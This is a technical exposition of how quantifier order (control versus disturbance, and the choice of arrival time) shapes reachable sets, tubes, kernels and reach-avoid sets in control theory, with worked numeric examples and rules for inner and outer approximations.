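In discrete time, at most one correction is possible between successive steps, so the maxmin and minmax sets may still differ when no more corrections can be added. The two-step example allows one correction. With it, the maxmin set is still [−0.5, 0.5] and the minmax set is still empty. These are the two feedback sets in the table, one for each order within a step. The gap depends on the step length. If the same two seconds are divided into four half-second steps, with control and disturbance each able to shift the state by 0.5 per step, the set is [−0.5, 0.5] in either order.

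### Strategies that respond to the other player

A limit of ever more corrections is awkward to work with, and much of the literature on continuous time defines feedback with strategies instead of signals. Kaynama and colleagues explain why the discrete-time rule fails in continuous time. A controller that sees the state at every instant also sees the disturbance's effect immediately, so it can respond arbitrarily fast even if it chooses first in the formula.

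A strategy for the disturbance is a map δ that takes a whole control signal u(·) and returns a disturbance signal δ[u](·). It is nonanticipative if, whenever two control signals agree up to some time s, the two responses also agree up to s. The disturbance may thus react to the control's past and present values, but not to its future ones. *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) uses this definition for both players, but requires agreement only "almost everywhere", so differences at isolated instants do not count.

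The set of states from which the control can reach the target then has the definition

{x₀ : ∀δ ∃u(·): ξ(t; x₀, u(·), δ[u](·)) ∈ T}.

The disturbance has the advantage even though ∀δ comes first, because δ responds to the control. In the two-step example with r = 0.5, let δ push away from zero: dₖ = 1 if xₖ + uₖ ≥ 0, and dₖ = −1 otherwise. This strategy uses only past and present values of u, so it is nonanticipative. Whatever u the controller chooses, |x₂| = |x₁ + u₁| + 1 ≥ 1, so the set is empty, just as it is when the control acts first in each step.

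The two sets agree for every target. A state fails the definition if some strategy δ makes every control signal miss the target. With two steps, δ assigns a d₀ to each u₀ and a d₁ to each pair (u₀, u₁), so such a δ exists exactly when ∀u₀∃d₀∀u₁∃d₁ the state misses the target. The negation is that ∃u₀∀d₀∃u₁∀d₁ the state reaches the target, which is the order in which the disturbance acts second at each step.

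The set given by the formula ∀δ∃u changes with what δ may depend on. If δ may depend only on past control values and not on the present one, the order becomes ∀d₀∃u₀∀d₁∃u₁, and the controller acts second. If δ may also depend on future control values, the set is the open-loop one. If δ may not depend on u at all, it is just a signal, and the set is the anticipative one. With the original case, these make up the four rows of the table, so a reader who sees only "for every disturbance strategy there is a control" has to look up the class of strategies to tell which row applies.

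Lecture slides by Chen (2019), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis I*, show how easily the distinction gets lost. The formula on the slides has ∀Γ before ∃u, where Γ is a nonanticipative disturbance strategy, and another slide correctly notes that the disturbance has the advantage because "it gets to react to the control!" But the explanation in words under the formula is "for all disturbances, there exists a control", and taken literally this describes the anticipative set. The differential equation that Chen derives removes the doubt. For reaching a goal it is

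∂V/∂t + min_u max_d (∂V/∂x)·f(x, u, d) = 0,

where V measures how far from the target the system ends up under best play. At each instant u minimises before d maximises, so d can depend on u. The strategy stands outside u in the definition, and the value d stands inside u in the equation.

In the open-loop pattern, one robot declares its entire plan and the other responds in the worst possible way. Chen calls this pattern conservative and unrealistic but quick to compute. When the aim is to reach a goal, the open-loop set is conservative because it lies inside the set for nonanticipative strategies. It is therefore a valid inner approximation of that set, but in the two-step example with r = 1.5 it is empty.

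### Isaacs' condition

In continuous time the question of who acts first within an instant often has no effect. Whether it does depends on f. Let p be any vector, so that p·f(x, u, d) is the speed of the state in the direction of p, scaled by the length of p. Isaacs' condition, after Rufus Isaacs, who wrote an early book on differential games, requires that

min_u max_d p·f(x, u, d) = max_d min_u p·f(x, u, d)

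for every state x and every p. On the left, d responds to u, and on the right u responds to d. The right side is never larger. Where the two are equal, neither player gains anything by seeing the other's present choice.

The condition holds whenever control and disturbance enter separately, f = g(x, u) + h(x, d). Both sides then equal the minimum of p·g plus the maximum of p·h. This covers every linear system with an additive disturbance and is why the minmax and maxmin sets for x′ = u + d could meet at 1.4.

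The minmax and maxmin of p·f differ for f = (u − d)² with u and d in [−1, 1] and p = 1. If the control chooses first, its best choice is u = 0, the disturbance responds with d = 1 or d = −1, and the value is 1. If the disturbance chooses first, the control sets u = d and the value is 0. Suppose the control must keep x(1) ≤ 0.5 in the system x′ = (u − d)². If it sees the current disturbance, it can hold x constant and succeed from every x₀ ≤ 0.5. If the disturbance sees the current control instead, it can make x rise at a speed of at least 1, so the control succeeds only from x₀ ≤ −0.5. Updating u more often does not close this gap, because the control must still commit to u on each interval before d is known. The disturbance can then raise x by at least the length of the interval, which adds up to at least 1 over the whole second.

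In discrete time, the order in which the control and disturbance are chosen within a step can matter even when they enter the dynamics in separate terms. In the two-step example, uₖ and dₖ appear in separate terms, but the set is either [−0.5, 0.5] or empty depending on that order. Isaacs' condition concerns velocities at an instant, whereas a step of fixed length lets the player who chooses second respond to the other's displacement over the whole step.

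Most of the theory assumes the condition. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025) describes it as the usual assumption for proving that a game has a value, meaning that the best result each player can guarantee is the same number. The paper studies a harder setting, in which the players know only a probability distribution over initial states and the exchange of minimum and maximum has to hold for averages over many states at once.

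*Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) instead lets the players randomise. In the example, a disturbance that picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, unseen by the controller, produces an average speed of u² + 1. This is at least 1 for every u, and the controller can guarantee 1 by choosing u = 0, so the randomised game has the value 1. A controller that cannot see the present disturbance should therefore not count on any of the advantage predicted by the maxmin computation, at least on average.

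### Discriminating and leadership kernels

Safety problems often have no final time. The controller must keep the state in a safe region K forever, and the problem is to find the initial states from which it can do so. Each of the two quantifier orders then defines a set with its own name.

A closed set S is a discriminating domain of a discrete-time system if, for every state in S and every disturbance value, some control value puts the next state in S. The discriminating kernel of K is the largest such set inside K. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, prove that the kernel contains exactly the states from which a control strategy that uses the current state and the current disturbance value can keep the system in K forever. (They write v for the control and u for the disturbance, the reverse of the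 notation here.) Starting from K, their algorithm repeatedly deletes the states at which, for some disturbance value, no control value puts the next state in the current set. Under mild conditions, the states that are never deleted form the kernel.

The leadership kernel uses the other quantifier order. It is the largest closed subset of K in which every state has a single control value that keeps the next state in the set for all disturbance values. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that the control has access to the disturbance's current action in the discriminating kernel but not in the leadership kernel.

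For the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + dₖ with |uₖ| ≤ 1, |dₖ| ≤ 1 and K = [−0.5, 0.5], the discriminating kernel is all of K, because the controller can choose uₖ = −dₖ and keep the state where it is. The leadership kernel is empty. With K = [−1, 1] the two kernels are equal, because uₖ = −xₖ cancels the current state and the disturbance can then move it at most to the edge of K.

In continuous time, S is a discriminating domain if max_d min_u f·ν ≤ 0 at every boundary point and for every outward direction ν, so that for any disturbance value some control value stops the state from moving outwards. S is a leadership domain if instead min_u max_d f·ν ≤ 0, so that one control value works against every disturbance value. The two definitions agree under Isaacs' condition. For x′ = u + d with both inputs bounded by 1, the interval [−0.5, 0.5] satisfies both, although in steps of one second it was only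 a discriminating domain. For x′ = (u − d)² with the same bounds and K = {x ≤ 0}, the discriminating kernel is K, but the leadership kernel is empty because a disturbance that responds to the control can raise x at a speed of at least 1 until it leaves K.

Cardaliaguet examines how much it matters, under Isaacs' condition, which player sees the other's move, or in his words "has a spy". If the controller sees the disturbance's move, it can keep the state in a discriminating domain for ever. If the disturbance sees the controller's move, the controller can still keep the state within any margin ε > 0 of the domain for any finite time. In the example x′ = u + d, with both bounded by 1, let the domain be the single point zero. A disturbance that always pushes in the same direction as the control (and upwards when u = 0) keeps the speed at least 1, so the state cannot stay at zero. But if the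 controller reverses a small push often enough, the disturbance reverses too, and the state stays as close to zero as desired. Kaynama and colleagues refer to this difference when they write that the disturbance "still holds a slight advantage" in their definition.

Kaynama and colleagues also use the name "discriminating kernel" for the set of states from which, for every nonanticipative disturbance strategy, some feedback control keeps the system in K up to a given time. Under this definition, the disturbance sees the current control, whereas in the other meaning of the term the controller sees the current disturbance. Their computations are for linear systems, where the two meanings differ at most by the slight advantage of seeing the other side's current input. The difference can be larger for nonlinear systems. For x′ = (u − d)², K = {x ≤ 0} and a horizon of one second, their definition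 gives x₀ ≤ −1, while a controller that sees the current disturbance can stay in K from every x₀ ≤ 0.

Discretising time can also produce an outer approximation where an inner one is needed. Cardaliaguet and colleagues approximate the continuous-time kernel by discrete-time kernels, slightly enlarging the set of possible next states at each step to allow for discretisation error. The discrete kernels converge to the continuous one as the time step shrinks, but each contains the continuous kernel, so they are outer approximations. A computed kernel may therefore include states from which no controller can keep the real system safe.

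Letting the controller respond to a complete feedback law can also give it advance knowledge of the disturbance, which is easy to miss. *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) considers an opponent who announces a feedback law, continuous in the state, at the start, and a keeper who responds with a control signal. In its example, a system in the plane, one coordinate, y, rises steadily, and the keeper has to hold the other, x, in [−1, 1]. The keeper's input is stronger early on, but later the opponent's is stronger and x also tends to move away from the centre. If the opponent can decide as it goes, the keeper loses from every state, and the discriminating kernel is empty. But for any single continuous law, there is at least one value of x at the changeover from which x can stay in bounds forever. A keeper who knows the law can work out that value and steer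 to it in time. There are therefore initial states from which "for every feedback law there is a control signal that keeps x in bounds" is true, but from which the keeper cannot win without knowing what the opponent will do later. Both inputs enter linearly, so Isaacs' condition holds, and the problem comes entirely from quantifying over whole laws.

### Late and inexact measurements

Real sensors are late and inexact, so an actual controller knows less than the feedback definitions assume. A delay acts like a long interval between corrections. In the line example with r = 0.4, a controller that receives each measurement τ seconds late does not know the last τ seconds of disturbance, which can have moved the state by up to 0.5τ. If the controller knows the initial state, a delay shorter than 0.8 seconds does not shrink the set, and the half-width stays at 1.4. With a longer delay the set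 is empty.

In the two-step example with r = 1.5, a controller that knows the state but not the current disturbance succeeds from |x₀| ≤ 1.5. If it knows x₀ exactly but measures x₁ with an error of up to ε, it has to bring x₁ + u₁ within 0.5 of zero for every x₁ that fits the measurement, because the last disturbance can move the state by 1. It can do this if ε ≤ 0.5, and the set of initial states from which it succeeds is then unchanged. For any larger ε, that set is empty.

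Bertsekas and Rhodes treat noisy measurements in linear systems with several coordinates. The controller keeps an ellipsoid that is guaranteed to contain the true state and treats its centre as the state. A Minkowski difference shrinks the target to the centres for which the whole ellipsoid fits inside it, and the method treats the corrections that new measurements make to the centre as an additional disturbance. The backward procedure for exact measurements then applies. As they point out, the result is sufficient but not necessary, because the ellipsoids are larger than the sets of states that fit the measurements and because the method allows combinations of estimation errors that cannot occur together. The computed set is therefore an inner approximation of the set of states from which a controller with those sensors can reach the target.

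## Maximal and minimal reachable sets and tubes

Once an engineer has settled what the controller can observe, whether the control gets ∃ or ∀ depends on what the target represents. If the target is a goal, the controller tries to enter it. The relevant set is then the maximal one, ∃u∀d, which contains the states from which some control reaches the target under every disturbance. If the target is an unsafe region, the controller tries to stay out. The relevant set is then the minimal one, ∀u∃d, which contains the states from which, for every control, some disturbance drives the system into the region. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that the names describe what the control does to the size of the set.

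### Which side to err on

Most practical questions concern tubes. For a time horizon H, the two tubes are

maximal: {x₀ : ∃u(·) ∀d(·) ∃t ∈ [0, H]: ξ(t; x₀, u(·), d(·)) ∈ T},

minimal: {x₀ : ∀u(·) ∃d(·) ∃t ∈ [0, H]: ξ(t; x₀, u(·), d(·)) ∈ T}.

Suppose the drone flies in a wind stronger than its motors, x′ = u + d with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |d| ≤ 1. Let T = [−1, 1] and H = 2 seconds. If T is a goal, the wind can keep a drone that starts outside T from reaching it, so the maximal tube is [−1, 1]. If T is unsafe, the wind can push the drone towards it at a net speed of at least 0.5, so the minimal tube is [−2, 2], which is larger than the maximal tube. A safety check that uses the maximal tube will therefore accept the position 1.5, from which the wind can force the drone into the unsafe region within one second.

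The direction of a numerical error matters in the same way. If an algorithm cannot compute the minimal tube [−2, 2] exactly, the outer approximation [−2.2, 2.2] leaves the drone 0.2 metres less usable space on each side. The inner approximation [−1.8, 1.8] omits the position 1.9, from which the wind can bring the drone to the edge of the region after 1.8 seconds. For a goal, the inner approximation errs on the safe side and the outer one does not.

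*Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) calls the minimal tube the "avoid set" because the system has to stay out of the whole tube, not just T. For the Hamilton-Jacobi method, Bansal and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an input with ∃ gets a minimum in the equation and an input with ∀ gets a maximum. The min over u and max over d for a goal therefore become a max over u and a min over d for an unsafe region.

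### From unavoidable states to safe ones

A component that has to keep a system safe needs the safe states, which are the complement of the minimal tube. Call the exact tube A. Negation flips every quantifier, as it did for the time-point sets, and here that includes the one on time:

not (∀u ∃d ∃t: ξ ∈ T) = ∃u ∀d ∀t: ξ ∉ T.

The complement of A is the safe set, which contains exactly the states from which one control signal keeps the system out of T for the whole horizon, whatever the disturbance does. If a computed set Â contains A, the complement of Â is an inner approximation of the safe set. In the drone example, the states with |x| > 2.2 all lie in the exact safe set |x| > 2.

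For whole signals this argument is pure logic and works for any f. For a controller and a disturbance that react to each other, it takes more. The set of unavoidable states is then {x₀ : ∃δ ∀u ∃t: ξ ∈ T}, where δ is a nonanticipative disturbance strategy, and its complement is

{x₀ : ∀δ ∃u ∀t: ξ ∉ T}.

This means that for each disturbance strategy, some control signal avoids T. But the controller does not know which strategy it faces. To show that it can still avoid T, we need a theorem that from every state, one of the two sides can force its preferred outcome. A game with only two outcomes has a value when this holds. Cardaliaguet proves such a result for an open target, one that does not include its boundary. From each state outside the target, either one player can force entry or the other can prevent it, but not both.

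When Isaacs' condition fails, there can be states from which neither side can guarantee the outcome it wants without seeing the other's current choice. In the earlier example x′ = (u − d)², with x > 0.5 unsafe for one second, the controller can guarantee safety from every x₀ ≤ 0.5 if it sees the current disturbance, but only from x₀ ≤ −0.5 if the disturbance sees the current control. Computing the unavoidable set under the first assumption gives x₀ > 0.5, with complement x₀ ≤ 0.5. Both sets are exact for a controller that sees the current disturbance, but the complement includes x₀ = 0, from which a controller that has to commit first cannot guarantee safety. Computing the unavoidable set under the second assumption gives x₀ > −0.5, and its complement is safe for either controller.

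The same mistake can occur with whole signals, for instance in Mitchell's minimal tube for two inputs, ∃d∀u∃t. Suppose the drone has |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5 and must stay in the corridor [−0.4, 0.4] for two seconds. If d is a plain signal, the ∃d∀u tube contains only the states already outside the corridor, because a controller that knows the wind in advance can cancel it. The complement is therefore the whole corridor. But a controller that measures its position once a second cannot stay in the corridor from any starting point, since the wind can move the drone by half a metre between measurements. Mitchell mentions one practical choice, letting the disturbance use nonanticipative strategies, which gives the advantage back to the disturbance.

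### When the arrival time is chosen

In both tube definitions, ∃t comes last, so the time of arrival may depend on the control and on the disturbance. Moving it to the front changes the set. Consider a system with one input,

x′ = u, with u in [1, 2],

let the unsafe target be the single point 1, and let the horizon be one second. The state always moves to the right, at a speed of at least 1. From any x₀ in [0, 1] it passes the point 1 within the second, whatever the input does, so the tube with ∀u∃t is [0, 1]. With ∃t∀u, every input has to bring the state to 1 at the same moment. After a time t the state can be anywhere in [x₀ + t, x₀ + 2t], and this interval is a single point only for t = 0. The time-point sets are therefore empty for every t > 0, and their union over the whole second is {1}.

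A program that computes a minimal tube as the union of the time-point sets will return {1}. It will classify 0.5 as safe, although the system is certain to hit the target from there within half a second. A finer time grid does not help, because even the exact union is not the minimal tube.

The right construction reverses the two operations. It first takes, for each fixed input signal, the union of the states that reach the target at some time in the interval, and then intersects these unions over all signals. In the example, u = 1 gives [0, 1] and u = 2 gives [−1, 1], and their intersection is already the exact tube. Wetzlinger and Althoff build their outer approximation of the minimal tube in this order. They can use a finite number of control signals because omitting signals can only enlarge the intersection, so the result is still an outer approximation.

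Mitchell illustrates the gap with x′ = b − 2, where |b| ≤ 1 and the target is [−1, 0]. The state moves left at a speed between 1 and 3, so the time-point set at t is [3t − 1, t], which is empty for t > 1/2. The union of these sets stops growing at [−1, 1/2], while the tube is [−1, t] and grows without limit. No time-point set contains any initial state in [1, 2], yet from x₀ = 1 the system enters the target within one second.

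For a goal, the union of the time-point sets may omit some states in the tube but includes none outside it. Take the drone with |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.5 and the goal [−0.4, 0.4], and let it arrive at any time within two seconds. From x₀ = 1.4, the control u = −1 moves the drone towards the goal at a speed of at least 0.5, so it arrives within two seconds. The ∃u∀d∃t tube is [−1.4, 1.4]. If the arrival time t is fixed in advance, the wind can spread the possible positions over a width of t, which must fit within the goal's width of 0.8. The time-point sets have half-width 0.4 + 0.5t up to t = 0.8 and are empty afterwards, so their union is [−0.8, 0.8]. Wetzlinger and Althoff use this union as their inner approximation of the maximal tube and point out that some error remains however small the time steps are.

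With feedback, the gap closes in this example because the controller can hold the drone in the goal once it arrives. The feedback set at time t has half-width 0.4 + 0.5t throughout the two seconds, so the union of these sets is [−1.4, 1.4]. The gap does not close for a system that cannot stop, such as x′ = u with u in [1, 2].

A tube for a goal also counts trajectories that pass through it. From x₀ = 1.4, the open-loop control u = −1 may leave the drone well past the goal. If the system has to remain in the set, the definition needs ∀t in place of ∃t. *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) calls the result a backward stay tube and defines it, like the reachable tube, with ∀δ∃u in front. The stay tube lies inside every time-point set for times up to the horizon, and each of these lies inside the reachable tube. In the drone example,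 the stay tube is [−0.4, 0.4], the time-point sets have half-width 0.4 + 0.5t, and the reachable tube is [−1.4, 1.4]. The stay tube of a region K is also the complement of the unavoidable tube for the outside of K, so the same computation can be used for safety questions.

### What forward and backward sets can prove

So far the sets have all been backward ones. A forward set with ∀d looks like a natural counterpart, but it answers a different question. Let

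x₁ = x₀ + d, with x₀ and d both in [−1, 1].

A state z is reached for every d if z − d lies in [−1, 1] for all d, and only z = 0 satisfies this. The system can reach 0 under any disturbance, but the initial state it must start from, x₀ = −d, depends on d. No single initial state guarantees arrival at 0, so the backward set with ∀d is empty. The forward set therefore doesn't help a controller that starts at a given x₀, and would help only if x₀ could be chosen after d is known.

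Mitchell (2007) compares eight such constructions: forward and backward sets and tubes, each with ∃u and with ∀u. He considers two kinds of safety question for a system with initial set I and unsafe set T. If the input is worst-case, such as a disturbance, the system must be safe for all inputs. If it is best-case, such as a control, each initial state needs only one safe input. The table lists what can be concluded when a construction does not overlap the other set (T for forward constructions, I for backward ones). For time-point sets, there must be no overlap at any time up to the horizon.

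| Construction | Worst-case input: safe for all? | Best-case input: does a safe one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| forward or backward, set or tube, with ∃u | yes, exactly when there is no overlap | yes, but an overlap settles nothing |
| backward tube with ∀u | no conclusion | yes, exactly when there is no overlap |
| backward sets with ∀u | no conclusion | no conclusion; an overlap proves there is none |
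| forward set or tube with ∀u | no conclusion | no conclusion |

The last row is easiest to see in Mitchell's example, where a point moves right at speed 1 while the input moves it up or down at a speed of at most 1. The point starts anywhere in [0, 2] × [−4, 4], and the block [5, 7] × [−2, 2] is unsafe. Every initial state can avoid the block by steering at full speed away from the middle line, because the point takes at least three seconds to reach the block's left edge and is then at least 3 away from that line. The forward tube with ∀u nevertheless contains (5, 0), which is in the block. Any input signal shifts the height by at most 3 in three seconds, so for each signal some initial state with horizontal position 2 ends up at (5, 0).

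The opposite error occurs if the two heights are exchanged, so that the initial set is [0, 2] × [−2, 2] and the block is [5, 7] × [−4, 4]. From (2, 0), no input can avoid the block, because the point's height is between −3 and 3 when it gets there. But the forward tube with ∀u ends at horizontal position 4, short of the block, because beyond that position the sets reached by always steering up and always steering down do not overlap. The backward tubes give the right answer in both cases.

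Mitchell concludes that forward sets with ∀u provide "no information" about the existence of a safe input. This is right if the input may depend on the initial state, as he allows when he discusses backward tubes, but too strong if one input signal must work for the whole initial set. In the case with the smaller block, under every signal, some initial state reaches (5, 0), so no single signal keeps all the initial states safe.

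His formula for the backward tube with ∀u also needs a correction. It fixes the arrival at time 0 and lets the start time −s vary, with s quantified after the input signal. Different values of s then use different stretches of the same signal, so they do not describe one trajectory. Suppose a robot stands in place P and has two commands. Command a leads from P into an unsafe room R, and command b leads from P into a corridor Q, from which both commands lead into R. From R, command b leads out to an exit. Every sequence of two commands takes the robot into R at some point. But under the signal "a, then b", a start two steps before time 0 ends at the exit, a start one step before uses only b and ends in Q, and a start at time 0 leaves the robot in P. None of these ends in R, so the formula leaves P out of the tube, and P is wrongly classified as safe.

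Mitchell's result about the backward tube holds when the start is fixed and the arrival time is free, as in the tubes of Wetzlinger and Althoff and of Goubault and Putot. His continuous examples are unaffected because their velocities depend only on the input. But the problem also affects his rule that running a forward algorithm on the time-reversed system computes the backward tube. With ∀u before ∃t, the rule yields the set in his formula. The rule is reliable for time-point sets and for tubes in which every quantifier is ∃.

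Only the backward tube settles the best-case question, so its numerical behaviour matters. Mitchell shows that this behaviour can be bad for exactly those systems that are easy to simulate. If nearby trajectories approach each other, rounding errors shrink in a forward computation and grow in a backward one. With a contraction rate of 1 per second, an error grows backward by a factor of about 22,000 over ten seconds. Mitchell also examines a model of a toggle circuit, whose output has twice the period of its input. Forward reachability had been enough to verify the circuit's behaviour, but an error in a backward computation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. Running a forward algorithm on the reversed system does not help, because the growth depends on which set is computed, not on the method.

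### Reaching a goal while avoiding a region

Many tasks combine the two readings, such as flying to a landing strip without hitting a building. With a goal G and an unsafe region L, Goubault and Putot discuss the backward reach-avoid set

{x₀ : ∃u ∀d: (∃t ∈ [0, H]: ξ(t) ∈ G) and (∀t′ ∈ [0, H]: ξ(t′) ∉ L)}.

Wetzlinger and Althoff give an equivalent definition in which the state has to remain in an allowed set until the end of the horizon.

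The reach-avoid set cannot be computed by intersecting a maximal tube for G with the complement of a minimal tube for L, because a different control may satisfy each condition. Suppose there is no wind, the drone has |u| ≤ 1 and four seconds, the goal is [3, 4] and the stretch [1, 2] is unsafe. From x₀ = 0 the drone can reach the goal, or it can avoid the unsafe stretch by hovering, but it cannot do both. The intersection therefore contains 0, while the reach-avoid set does not.

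The definitions also differ in how long the avoidance has to last. Goubault and Putot require it up to the horizon, and note that an earlier definition requires it only until the system reaches the goal. For x′ = u with u in [1, 2], let the goal be G = [2, 3], the set to avoid L = [6, 7] and the horizon H = 6. From 0, the system always reaches G within two seconds, but even at the lowest speed it also reaches L by the end of the horizon. So 0 belongs to the set under the earlier definition but not under the stricter one. The earlier definition is enough if the drone lands at the goal, but if it flies on, only the stricter one guarantees avoidance up to the horizon.

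The stricter definition is easier to compute with. For a fixed control u, the sentence "for every d, the system reaches G and avoids L" splits into "for every d, it reaches G" and "for every d, it avoids L". The reach-avoid set is therefore

⋃ over u of (R(u) minus A(u)),

where R(u) contains the states from which the system enters G under every disturbance, and A(u) those from which it enters L under some disturbance. An inner approximation needs R(u) from the inside and A(u) from the outside. It may also leave out controls, since that only shrinks a union, and Goubault and Putot recommend the method only for a finite number of them. If avoidance ends on arrival, the two halves share the arrival time and the sentence no longer splits. But the stricter set lies inside the other one, so an inner approximation of it serves for both.

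How much a finite selection covers depends on the controls in it. Let |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, with G = [2, 3], L = {x ≥ 6} and H = 4. Under the constant control u = 1, the drone's speed is between 0.5 and 1.5. It is sure to reach G from [0, 3] and sure to avoid L from x₀ < 0. These sets don't overlap, so this control contributes nothing. If the control is instead u = 1 for two seconds and then u = 0, the drone is sure to reach G from [1, 3] and sure to avoid L from x₀ < 2, so this control contributes the interval [1, 2).

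Goubault and Putot also define a forward reach-avoid set, which contains the points of the goal that the system reaches for every disturbance while avoiding L. They illustrate it with a cannon behind a wall. The bullet's mass is the disturbance and lies in a known range, while the initial speed and angle can vary. They prove that no shot hits the wall, and that for every mass and every point of a target window, some shot passes through that point. As with x₁ = x₀ + d, the right shot may depend on the mass, so a gunner who does not know the mass cannot use this result to hit a given point.

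## Rules for approximating a quantified set from the inside

To approximate reachable sets, practical methods replace curved shapes with polytopes, nonlinear functions with linear ones, or all disturbances with a few samples. Whether a replacement makes the computed set larger or smaller depends on the quantifiers. In an inner approximation, for linear and nonlinear systems alike, no replacement may enlarge the set. If even one does, the computed set is no longer guaranteed to lie inside the true one, however accurate the other replacements are.

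### Shrink the ∃ sets and enlarge the ∀ sets

A sentence with ∃u is harder to satisfy when u has fewer possible values, and a sentence with ∀d is harder to satisfy when d has more. An inner approximation therefore needs a subset of the true values for each ∃ variable and a superset for each ∀ variable. It may also use a smaller target. The opposite changes give an outer approximation.

In the line example with r = 3.5, the ∃u∀d set has half-width 3.5 − 1 + 2 = 4.5. If a program bounds the control's shift by 1.9 instead of 2 and the disturbance's by 1.1 instead of 1, it returns 4.3, which is a valid inner approximation. But if it rounds both bounds outwards, to 2.2 and 1.1, it returns 4.6, and the computed set includes states from which the control cannot guarantee arrival.

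Whether to overestimate or underestimate an input's influence depends on the set being approximated. In the minimal set ∀u∃d, the disturbance is existentially quantified, so Wetzlinger and Althoff underestimate its influence and overestimate that of the control to get an inner approximation. They do the reverse for the outer approximation, which is needed to check safety.

In nonlinear systems, the influence of one variable depends on the values of the others, so a method can only bound it. Take the earlier product z = x·y, with the disturbance x in [3, 5] and the control y in [1, 3]. The values of z reachable for every x are [5, 9], and z is 8 at the midpoints. Changing x by 1 changes z by between 1 and 3, and changing y by 1 changes z by between 3 and 5. For an inner approximation, Goubault and Putot use the least influence of y and the greatest influence of x, which gives 8 ± (3 − 3),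 the single point 8. For an outer approximation, they use the greatest influence of y and the least influence of x, which gives 8 ± (5 − 1), or [4, 12]. The inner result is valid but almost useless, because the bounds are loose on such a wide domain.

### Treat errors in the model as disturbances

Many methods write the solution of a differential equation as a polynomial plus a remainder for which only bounds are known. The remainder has one definite value for each combination of inputs, but ∃ would count a state as reachable if any value within the bounds made it so, even if the actual value did not. An inner approximation therefore needs ∀ over the remainder, and an outer approximation needs ∃.

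Suppose that in one second a drone moves from x₀ to x₀ + u + e, where |u| ≤ 1 and e is an error of magnitude at most 0.1 from neglected drag. The target is |x| ≤ 0.4. The set of starting positions from which the drone can reach the target has half-width 1.5 if e is quantified with ∃, and 1.3 if it is quantified with ∀. Drag always opposes the motion, so a drone that starts at 1.5 and flies left at full speed may end at 0.6, outside the target.

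If ∀e comes before ∃u in the formula, the controller can cancel an error that it does not know. For the target |x| ≤ 0.05, the order ∀e∃u gives a set of half-width 0.95, while ∃u∀e gives the empty set.

For their steered vehicle, Goubault and Putot apply ∀ to two remainder terms, which come after the control and are followed only by the arrival time. These terms are small enough that the inner and outer approximations of each coordinate, taken separately, agree to within 10⁻⁵.

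### What a finite number of tests can prove

Testing finitely many disturbances gives an outer approximation of a set with ∀d, because a state that passes against those disturbances may fail against another. Testing finitely many controls gives an inner approximation of a set with ∃u, as long as the method checks each of these controls against all disturbances. The approximation is inner because including more controls could only add states.

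Testing only the extreme disturbances is a common shortcut. It is exact if the final state depends linearly on finitely many disturbance values and the target is convex, because the corners of D then produce the corners of the set of possible final states. It can fail for nonlinear systems. Suppose a state x₀ moves to x₀ + 1 − d² with |d| ≤ 1, and the target is x ≤ 0.5. The extremes d = 1 and d = −1 leave the state unchanged, so the test accepts every x₀ ≤ 0.5. But d = 0 moves the state by 1, so the exact set is x₀ ≤ −0.5. The test also fails if it leaves out disturbances that change over time, such as the push in the earlier car example, which reverses after half a second.

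Sampling both inputs is not guaranteed to give either an inner or an outer approximation. Goubault and Putot warn of this when they use samples to judge how tight their results are. For the vehicle's position along its initial heading, sampling gives [−0.1, 0.595]. They prove an inner approximation of [−0.095, 0.590] and an outer one of [−0.1, 0.605]. The sampled interval is exact in this case, but the samples alone do not prove it.

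### Moving ∃ to the left

The ∃u∀d set lies inside the ∀d∃u set, so an inner approximation of the ∃u∀d set is also an inner approximation of the ∀d∃u set, but the reverse can fail. In longer formulas too, moving an ∃ to the left past a ∀ can only shrink the set, because the chosen value can no longer depend on the ∀ variable. For a controller that measures the state before each of two steps, the order is ∃u₀∀d₀∃u₁∀d₁. Moving ∃u₁ next to ∃u₀ gives the open-loop set, which is therefore an inner approximation of the closed-loop set. Similarly, the union of time-point sets is an inner approximation of the maximal tube because it moves ∃t in front of ∀d.

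Swapping the quantifiers sometimes makes a computation tractable. The exact formula for the minimal set ∀u∃d adds the disturbance's shifts to the target and then subtracts the control's. Wetzlinger and Althoff know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the addition when inequalities describe the target, so for the inner approximation they subtract first. The result is an inner approximation because this order corresponds to ∃d∀u, but it can be much smaller than the exact set. In the line example with r = 1.5, the ∀u∃d set has half-width 0.5, while subtracting first gives the empty set. Wetzlinger and Althoff note that some of this error remains even as the time step goes to zero.

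### Splitting domains

Bounds on a variable's influence are tighter on a smaller domain, so many programs split domains into pieces, solve the problem on each piece and combine the answers. Splitting is exact for the leading quantifier. "There is an x in [−1, 1]" means the same as "there is one in [−1, 0] or there is one in [0, 1]", and a leading ∀ splits the same way, with "and" in place of "or". Goubault and colleagues prove how splitting affects the inner quantifiers.

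Their example is the earlier sentence ∀x ∈ [−1, 1] ∃y ∈ [−1, 1]: x + y = 0, which is true. If a program splits the domain of y, it gets one sentence with y in [−1, 0] and another with y in [0, 1]. Both are false, since y would need the opposite sign for half of the x values, so the program rejects a true sentence. Splitting an ∃ domain after a ∀ gives an inner approximation because a single piece has to work for every value of the ∀ variable.

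Splitting a ∀ domain behind an ∃ has the opposite effect. Consider

∃x ∈ [−1, 1] ∀y ∈ [−1, 1]: |x + y| ≤ 0.5.

No single x works for every y in [−1, 1], because the tolerance is below 1. However, x = 0.5 works for every y in [−1, 0], and x = −0.5 works for every y in [0, 1]. A program that checks the two halves separately and combines the results with "and" therefore accepts a false sentence, because it allows a different x for each half. The result is an outer approximation.

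A program that splits both ∃ and ∀ domains can drop states that belong to the set and add states that do not, so Goubault and colleagues call the combination unusable. For inner approximations, they replace each piece of an ∃ domain with a single point, usually its midpoint. This leaves only ∀ variables, whose domains the program can split without error. The program accepts a box of initial states if one choice of points works for all pieces of the ∀ domains.

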